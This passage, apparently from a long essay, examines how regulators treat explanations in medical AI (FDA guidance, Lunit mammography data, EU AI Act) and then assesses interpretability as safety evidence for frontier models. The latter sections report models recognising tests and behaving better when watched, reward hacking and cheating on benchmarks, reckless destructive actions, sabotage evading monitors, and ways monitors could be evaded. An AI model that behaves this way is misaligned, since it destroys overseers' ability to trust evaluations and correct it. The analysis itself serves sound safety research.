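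The current FDA guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and corrects a version issued three weeks earlier. The FDA's 2022 interpretation of the criteria had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the 2026 revision moved most of the discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Urgency now counts against software mainly because a hurried clinician has no time to review the basis for its output. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

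### What clinicians should be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language the software's general method, the data behind it and the results of its validation studies. For each patient, the software should point out relevant facts and any missing or unexpected inputs.

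Most of this concerns how the developer built and tested the software. A clinician could receive nearly all of it without learning how a neural network reached a particular answer.

The FDA also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to their patient. This is easy when the software matches test results to a practice guideline, because the clinician can open the guideline and repeat the match. Clinicians can't check a neural network this way, because its logic isn't written down in a document they can open.

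One of the FDA's examples comes close to requiring an attribution. It describes software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that reads a patient's records, including findings from the latest mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. The software fails the fourth criterion because its developer doesn't properly disclose the inputs or give enough detail about the development and validation data, and because clinicians can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

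The FDA does not recommend any test of whether a list of key variables is faithful to the model. It mentions usability testing, which could show that clinicians understand the list even if the list is wrong. Attribution methods can disagree about which variables matter, and a clinician could receive any of the resulting lists as the basis for a recommendation.

In the guidance, the FDA distinguishes two forms of automation bias, following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It treats enough time and information as the protection against both. The trial in which clinicians followed a biased model even though heatmaps revealed its bias gives some reason to doubt that information is enough. But the heatmaps were a different kind of explanation from the one the FDA describes, and a summary of the model's training data and weak points might have helped the clinicians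 more.

### Triage software that may not point

FDA (2020) codified a class of radiology software that moves urgent scans up a specialist's list, two years after authorising the first product of this type. The regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080 (reproduced by FindLaw), bars these products from pointing users to any particular part of a scan. They also can't remove a scan from the list, so a specialist still reads every one.

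The FDA says these products give no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. BriefCase-Triage, which flags possible blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons, includes small preview images in its alerts. According to the FDA record, these images are for information only, and doctors may not use them for diagnosis beyond the notification.

The special controls, conditions the FDA attaches to a class of moderate-risk devices, focus on performance. The company must describe its algorithms and their limitations, set its test plan in advance and show that the software improves triage, for instance by helping specialists open urgent scans sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance for each group. The labelling must describe when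 the software may fail.

None of the controls requires an explanation of an individual alert. A doctor learns that a scan may show a clot, but not where, and has to search the whole scan. A mark on the image would be a clinical claim about where the disease is, so a company that wants to add marks has to use a different regulation and test whether they are accurate.

### A mammography product with a heatmap

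Lunit INSIGHT MMG, sold by the South Korean company Lunit, is one of the products that can show doctors where disease may be. It helps them find breast cancer on screening mammograms by marking suspicious areas with a heatmap and giving each breast a score for the likelihood of cancer. FDA (2026) cleared version 1.1.10 in April 2026 because it was substantially equivalent to version 1.1.6, which was already on the market.

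Doctors may look at this output only after completing their own first reading, and it doesn't replace their full review. This rule is a sensible defence against automation bias, since a doctor who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the software's output. It also resembles the routine that several radiologists in Thailand described in interviews.

The regulation for this class, 21 CFR 892.2090, is stricter than the one for triage. A company must measure how accurate the software is by itself and show that it improves the performance of the doctors who use it. If the software marks locations, the company must test those marks too. *Lunit INSIGHT MMG*, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics' copy of the 2021 record for version 1.1.6, includes the regulation's text.

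Lunit tested each version on 2,412 mammograms, probably the same ones both times.

| Measure | Version 1.1.6 (2021) | Version 1.1.10 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.903 | 0.910 |
| The same, with location judged by overlap | 0.781 | 0.817 |
| The same, with location judged by the map's maximum | 0.792 | 0.873 |
| Sensitivity | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Specificity | 75.6% | 81.5% |

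The two measures listed below the area under the ROC curve normally count a pair of mammograms, one with cancer and one without, as correctly ranked only if the software also marks the right place. On that definition, the new version ranked the mammogram with cancer higher but failed the overlap test in about 9% of pairs (0.910 − 0.817). At its default setting, the new version misses slightly more cancers (sensitivity fell by about 3 percentage points) but raises fewer false alarms (specificity rose by about 6 points).

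Lunit's account of the primary test of its updated model appears to contain a mistake. The goal was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 0.903, the old version's result. Lunit reports that it met this goal, but the published interval runs from 0.896 to 0.925. The estimate itself, 0.910, does exceed 0.903, and Lunit may have described the criterion wrongly.

The evidence that the software helps doctors comes from a 2021 study in which twelve doctors read 240 mammograms, first alone and then with the software. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.754 to 0.805, a gain of 0.051 with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.075. With the software, they recalled about 6 percentage points more of the women with cancer and about 1.5 points fewer of the women without it, though the second change could be due to chance.

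Because the assisted reading always came second, some of the improvement may come from looking at the mammogram twice. The study also compared reading with both a score and a heatmap to reading without software, so it can't show what the heatmap added. The software alone scored 0.863 on the same mammograms, higher than any doctor unaided and higher than the doctors' average with its help. The doctors apparently rejected some good advice, which fits the view in the Thai interviews that doctors more often trust AI too little than too much.

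Lunit had updated the AI model for the 2026 version, but its public summary contains no new study with doctors. The summary relies on the test of the software alone and on equivalence to the earlier version.

Lunit's summary also reports no test of the heatmap's faithfulness, such as a comparison with a randomised network or an experiment that covers patches of the image. The regulation requires neither test. The summary doesn't describe how the software produces the heatmap, so the heatmap may not come from a saliency method.

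That is reasonable if doctors use the map only to decide where to look, because they can examine the marked tissue themselves. For this purpose, an accurate location matters more than a faithful account of the network. But the tests don't support the inference that the network gave a high score because of something in the marked area.

The regulation addresses shortcuts differently, by requiring companies to analyse performance separately for important groups, including images from different equipment. This could have exposed the problem in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where a network scored much better on combined images from two hospital systems than on images from either alone. Lunit lists 1,689 mammograms from Hologic machines, 482 from GE and 241 from Siemens, but its public summary doesn't give the software's accuracy for each manufacturer.

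Other companies' products can influence doctors earlier. According to Innolitics, radiologists and emergency physicians use ChestView US, which highlights suspicious areas on chest X-rays, during their first reading. Its developer tested it alone on 3,884 X-rays and with doctors on 240 cases. In the test with doctors, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.158 for emergency physicians and by 0.057 for radiologists. The emergency physicians gained more, but they have less training in reading X-rays and may find it harder to recognise a wrong mark.

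### The FDA's principles for AI devices

In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles for the transparency of medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage companies to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance, as well as its logic, meaning how it reached an output, "when available". That qualifier allows for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

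The FDA refers to these principles in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The draft recommends what companies should include when they apply to market such a device, so that the agency can judge its safety and effectiveness (FDA, 2025). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

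The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess the risks of generative devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Such devices can explain their answers in writing. Unlike a mark on a mammogram, a written explanation can't be checked for correct location, so the FDA may need to address faithfulness more directly.

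### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union regulates AI in medical devices through its Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act of 2024. The Medical Device Regulation generally requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act classifies devices that use AI and need this assessment as high-risk, so most AI software for radiology is high-risk.

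Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. On the most natural reading, a developer without an explanation tool doesn't have to build one, as long as the hospital can interpret the output without it.

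Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people supervising the system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. It mentions available interpretation tools as one thing that can help them interpret the output. A heatmap could be such a tool, but the article sets no standard for its quality.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the system's general logic, the main design choices, the test results and an assessment of the technical measures that users need to interpret the output. A company might want to document the system's logic with a circuit, but in Mahale's experiment different analysts' circuits for the same model led to conflicting statements of its logic. None of these provisions specifies a test of faithfulness, although Article 15 explicitly requires an appropriate level of accuracy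 and robustness.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it excludes most patients. A person can ask the organisation that made the decision what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, and it isn't on that list. The list does include systems for triaging emergency patients and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

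If a doctor recalls a woman after an AI system marks her mammogram, she would therefore normally have no right to an explanation under Article 86. EU data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions, but mainly when no human has a meaningful part in them, so it doesn't apply when a doctor reviews the mammogram.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product laws, including medical devices. Until then, developers of diagnostic software still have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation and software that performs reliably for its intended use.

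Once the duties begin, a company can combine the paperwork for both laws in one technical file, and the notified body can check both in one assessment. In December 2025, however, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI would no longer apply to them directly. Any such duties would then have to come through device law.

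### Whether validation is enough

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue against making explanations a condition for clinical use. They think explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but current methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the model found important information, and the doctor has to guess what that information was. People tend to guess that the model saw what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from other hospitals.

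Medicine already accepts some treatments without knowing how they work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and that how lithium affects mood remains uncertain. Good trials can still show that such drugs help.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while an AI system's inputs depend on the local scanners and patients. The pneumonia network did worse in Indiana. This variation is a reason for more validation, repeated locally and over time. There is a better argument for explanations in the work of DeGrave and colleagues, who found that a shortcut can be present at the test hospitals too. Looking inside the model might then reveal a fault that none of the available test sets would expose. But this supports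 explanations as a tool for investigators, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

A more practical objection is that validation gives only average error rates, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer. With the sensitivity and specificity of Lunit's new version, the software would flag about 4 of those 5 women and about 184 of the 995 without cancer. Only about one in 46 flagged women would have the disease, and the doctor couldn't identify her from the error rates alone.

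The doctor needs information about each case, but most of it can come from the marked tissue, earlier mammograms and further tests. A mark in the right place helps the doctor find the relevant tissue even if it doesn't reflect how the network reached its output, so accurate localisation meets this need better than a faithful explanation does.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) offer the best reply in *In Defence of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They accept that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that an approximation can still help clinicians learn how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify decisions that AI has influenced.

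The first of these benefits is plausible, since the radiologists in Thailand had learned to recognise their system's typical mistakes. But the explanation must be related to those mistakes, and the maps in Chapagai and colleagues' study did little to separate correct findings from false alarms. The evidence on joint accuracy is mixed, and for much of it we can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

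Justification is a separate argument for explanations because it doesn't require them to improve accuracy. Amann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that leaving out explanations threatens basic values of medical ethics, including patients' autonomy. A patient deciding whether to consent to surgery is entitled to know why the doctor recommends it. Telling the patient that the software has a good record seems a poor answer, even if that record is a good reason to use the software.

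This argument is persuasive about what doctors owe patients, but it makes it more important that explanations be faithful. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the software found a shadow at the base of the left lung, when most of the score came from the hospital's marker in the corner of the image. The patient would then agree to treatment for a false reason. A doctor without a reliable explanation could still describe what is visible on the scan, what the software recommended and how often it is wrong. That would respect the patient's autonomy better than showing them an untested heatmap.

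Regulators could write this distinction into their rules. A company that presents a heatmap only as a guide to location would have to test whether it marks the right place, as Lunit did. A company that presents one as the reason for a score would also have to publish the results of randomisation and patch-covering tests. Setting a pass mark would be hard because faithfulness tests often disagree, but even without one, hospitals would learn whether the heatmap had been tested for faithfulness.

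## Circuit-level findings as safety evidence for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. They publish much of their evidence in system cards, which report their tests of a new model and their conclusions. Anthropic's cards combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model, most of it simpler than a circuit, so they show how much weight a developer gives to internal evidence.

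### Probes, features and translated activations

A circuit traces how a model produces a behaviour, whereas a probe is only a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and its probes can detect it in real time.

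A probe can be good at detecting cheating without explaining it. But it learns from examples of a known problem, and its accuracy doesn't show that the signal it uses causes the cheating.

Finding features with a sparse autoencoder doesn't require labelled examples, but somebody has to name the features afterwards. Anthropic used such features to assess Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the autoencoder covered one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers picked out the important features with gradient attributions, which are related to the calculations behind heatmaps. The features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such labels make a finding vivid, and they need at least as much checking as the label "name mover" did.

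A newer type of tool translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other, $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction error small:

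$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The description has to contain real information about the activation for $R$ to rebuild it, but this formula doesn't require every part of the description to be true. Suppose the activation records only that the user works in medicine, and $V$ writes "a nurse who has just finished a night shift". $R$ can recover the medical part from the word "nurse" and ignore the shift, so the invented detail barely affects the reconstruction. An auditor reading the sentence can't tell which part came from the activation.

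Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. They used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. They rightly checked these findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts, since the tool's output can contain fabrications. AI agents equipped with the tool also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. This is more encouraging than the AuditBench results, in which tools with access to model internals did worse than the best tools without it.

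### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In pre-release tests, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, which raised the question of whether it would behave as well in real use.

Researchers compared the model's internal activity at different stages of training. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became active more often during post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users. Such features were also active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

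The researchers then suppressed the features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed direction while the model runs. In its simplest form, steering against feature $i$ changes the activation to

$$h' = h - \alpha\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model remarked on being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests had grown during training and affected some of its behaviour, even when the model didn't mention it.

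The alarming part of this result is more robust than the reassuring part, because suppressing the features made the model behave worse whether or not they were labelled correctly. The model still behaved fairly well under steering, but that is reassuring only if the steering stopped it from recognising the test. If the model had a second way of recognising tests, it might have behaved well because it still recognised this one.

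Steering can also make a model behave badly just by disrupting it. Researchers can check for this by steering with the same strength along unrelated directions, much as Friedman and Song compared their chosen features with other features.

The steering experiment was a small part of the assessment. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* also covers flattery, self-serving bias, deliberate underperformance on research tasks, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Anthropic used the internal evidence to estimate how far it could trust behavioural tests. This is much easier than replacing those tests with internal evidence, and is probably the best use of such evidence in these cards.

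### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, the finding is useful to the developer, because teaching the model which actions are forbidden wouldn't fix the fault.

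The claim that the model is "aware" of wrongdoing needs support. A feature for wrongdoing may be active simply because the transcript contains wrongdoing. To test this, researchers could give the model the same transcript and ask for a summary. If the feature is just as active when the model only reads about the action, its activity is weak evidence about the model's state when it acts.

A finding in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Test prompts often differ from real ones in their wording, and a probe might detect that difference even in a randomised network, as probes did with film reviews. The size of the effect on behaviour is therefore the more important part of the finding.

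The models' behaviour, rather than evidence about their internals, changed Anthropic's overall risk judgement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

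For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic combined internal tools with an automated audit. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for various internal states. A score of 6 or more meant the tools' readings connected the state to a specific choice. One of these states was evaluation awareness, in which the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice.

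By this measure, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The online writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

The complaint is fair, because the size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, all of it in the 57% where the model did not recognise the test. The rate in those transcripts would be about 1.75%, which is higher but not alarming. But a model may recognise a test most easily when the temptation is strongest, and without that recognition it might have misbehaved in many of the other 43%. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 tried to measure this by suppressing the recognition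 and running the test again.

The share of high scores also depends on how an AI investigator interprets the model and how an AI judge interprets the investigator's findings. Running the same pipeline on ordinary conversations, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, would help estimate how many high scores are false alarms.

### The December 2026 update

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms in a neural network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving workable. Tools that do this now inform monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough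 to be a primary line of defence.

The move is partly a response to problems with monitoring models' written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks that its models carried out on real systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking".

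Because the event is already known, the investigator can look for causes in one transcript, change the context and see whether the behaviour disappears.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is similarly cautious. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

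### Brain scans, layers and a misguided quest

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which describes a more ambitious use of interpretability as safety evidence. ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy for models more dangerous than those of the time. The sketches are hypothetical arguments that such a model would not cause a catastrophe through sabotage. One relies on mechanistic interpretability, one on controls that would hold even if the model were hostile, and one on evidence that training gave the model no incentive to develop harmful aims.

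The interpretability sketch essentially argues that a model planning sabotage would show internal signs of it, so a developer who searches properly for those signs and finds none can treat the model as safe. The argument therefore depends on the search's detection rate. Running the search on models trained to deceive can help measure that rate.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that developers will one day give a model something like a brain scan, a check-up with a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. They would then treat the model and scan it again, as a doctor might with a patient. The essay sets a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

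Comparing current interpretability tools to brain scans makes the tools sound more reliable than they have been shown to be. Doctors can trust a brain scan because other doctors have compared many scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. Nobody has a comparable collection of deceptive and honest models, apart from those with planted faults. Lindsey's update also suggests that the 2027 goal will be hard to meet, though still possible, since a tool might detect most problems without fully explaining the model.

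Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument was that a deceptive AI can say whatever its evaluators want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda (2025) now rejects this conclusion in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. The argument correctly identifies the weakness of behavioural tests, but it assumes that interpretability has no equally basic problems. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent.

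Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer in a broader defence. How much a layer adds depends on what the others miss. Suppose reading a model's outputs catches 80 of 100 incidents and an internal monitor catches 50. If their successes are unrelated, the two together miss 10. If the internal monitor catches only incidents that are also obvious from the outputs, they still miss 20, and the monitor adds nothing. A mediocre monitor that mainly detects reasoning absent from the outputs could therefore be more useful than a better one that catches the same incidents as reading the outputs.

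In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a society, which people can't usefully explain by tracing every small part. They also think the field has produced little for the effort put into it, and they include saliency maps among its disappointments. They favour studying a model from the top down, through patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

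Their criticism is strongest against the hope of a complete parts list, and major laboratories have since moved some way towards their position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited the Sonnet 4.5 work as a case in which simple steering did better than complex methods.

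Top-down methods need the same controls as circuit analyses. A direction that seems to represent honesty may represent something else, or changing it may affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Even in a complex network, investigators can use a partial account of a mechanism to find a particular fault.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to evaluate the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm and to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. The code gives question sets, realistic tasks, adversarial testing and deliberately flawed models as examples of evaluation methods. Developers choose which methods to use, so they may offer a circuit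 as evidence but don't have to.

The code calls for scientific rigour, including results that are reproducible and hold outside the test setting. Read strictly, this requirement would already exclude many circuit claims, because analysts who make different reasonable choices find different circuits. The code also gives making a model's written reasoning transparent as an example of an emerging safety measure, but it sets no test of faithfulness for internal evidence.

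California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

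Neither state prescribes a method for showing that a model isn't deceptive. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The exemption would probably cover a company that sincerely relied on a weak circuit finding, at least until courts or regulators decide what counts as reasonable. Unlike the makers of mammography software, developers don't have to show that an internal finding improves anyone's decisions.

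### "This model has no mechanism for deceiving its evaluators"

Suppose a developer makes this claim in a system card and supports it with a circuit. Its researchers have found features for deception and traced how the model answers questions about its own conduct. The deception features do not contribute to those answers, and a search over many other prompts finds no other route by which they could. The claim follows only if the features are real, the circuit is the actual mechanism, the search was complete, the result holds in deployment, and the reader weighs the evidence correctly.

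To establish that its deception features are real, the developer should run the same procedure on randomised copies of the model and show that they don't produce equally good features. It should also show that the features distinguish deceiving from reading about deception. For example, a deception feature should be active when the model bluffs in a card game, but not when it makes an honest mistake or summarises a novel about a con artist.

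Because the claim is negative, missed cases matter more than false alarms. A feature that responds to bluffing but not to misleading half-truths would be real and still give the developer a false sense of security. The developer therefore needs to collect many known examples of different kinds of deception and measure what share of them activates the feature.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is a good example of the work it takes to show that a circuit is the mechanism behind a behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions). They traced the drop to an interaction between harm and refusal features that kept attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% (120 questions).

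That recovers 58 of the 67 lost answers, which is strong evidence that the feature matters. It doesn't fully settle the question an evaluator would care about most, which is whether the model was withholding the answer strategically. An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give, so the model may no longer have been able to identify the right answer. But it may have deliberately chosen wrong answers to about half of the questions.

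Swapping the two options would help to distinguish a model that has lost the answer and falls back on the letter A from one that is avoiding the correct answer. After the swap, the first would start getting some questions right, while the second would stay wrong. The researchers present their results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. For a safety claim, the developer should write down such predictions before running the experiment, and a second team that chooses its own ablations and metrics should reach the same conclusion.

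The hardest condition to meet is that the search was complete. Error nodes, backup components and features missing from the dictionary can all hide a mechanism. To show that its search would have found such a mechanism, the developer needs a detection rate from a blind audit with hundreds of planted faults.

A model may also deceive without any mechanism specific to deception. It might learn in training which descriptions of its conduct score well, and give those descriptions whether or not they are accurate. It would not need to represent them as false, so a search for lying features could find nothing even though the descriptions mislead evaluators. The developer has to state which kinds of misleading behaviour the claim covers, and test for the others by comparing the model's answers with records of what it did.

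A circuit-level finding may not hold in deployment. The deployed model may differ from the one the researchers studied, for example because of later training, and it will certainly receive inputs that they didn't try. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a small, tentative illustration. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

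If researchers had traced the model's circuits only on prompts that looked like benchmarks, they would have studied it under conditions where it cheats about a fifth as often. They need to repeat the analysis on the final version of the model and on samples of real use, including long tasks with tools. A monitor that runs after release is better suited to this than a one-off circuit analysis, because it can respond to inputs that nobody foresaw. But developers should avoid training the model to satisfy that monitor, because the model may learn to avoid detection. *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares interpretability to a test set, which developers keep out of training so that they can use it to check the result fairly.

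Circuit-level findings are useful as safety evidence only if readers weigh them correctly. A system card may reach regulators, customers and the company's own executives, most of whom can't check a circuit. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these cards, thinks that even the developer's final judgements are partly intuitive. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", though he believes the decisions are mostly good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

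Developers could help reviewers by printing the detection rate and false-alarm rate next to each internal finding. Only an experiment on reviewers, like Jabbour's on clinicians, would show whether they use these rates properly.

The claim also depends on all five conditions holding. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If a reader initially saw a 10% chance that the model could deceive its evaluators, and a failed condition leaves that estimate unchanged, the remaining risk is 41% of 10%, or about 4%. The argument has more than halved the risk, which is useful, but a reader who took the claim at face value would think the risk was zero. Reducing it to about 0.5% would require each condition to have a 99% chance of holding.
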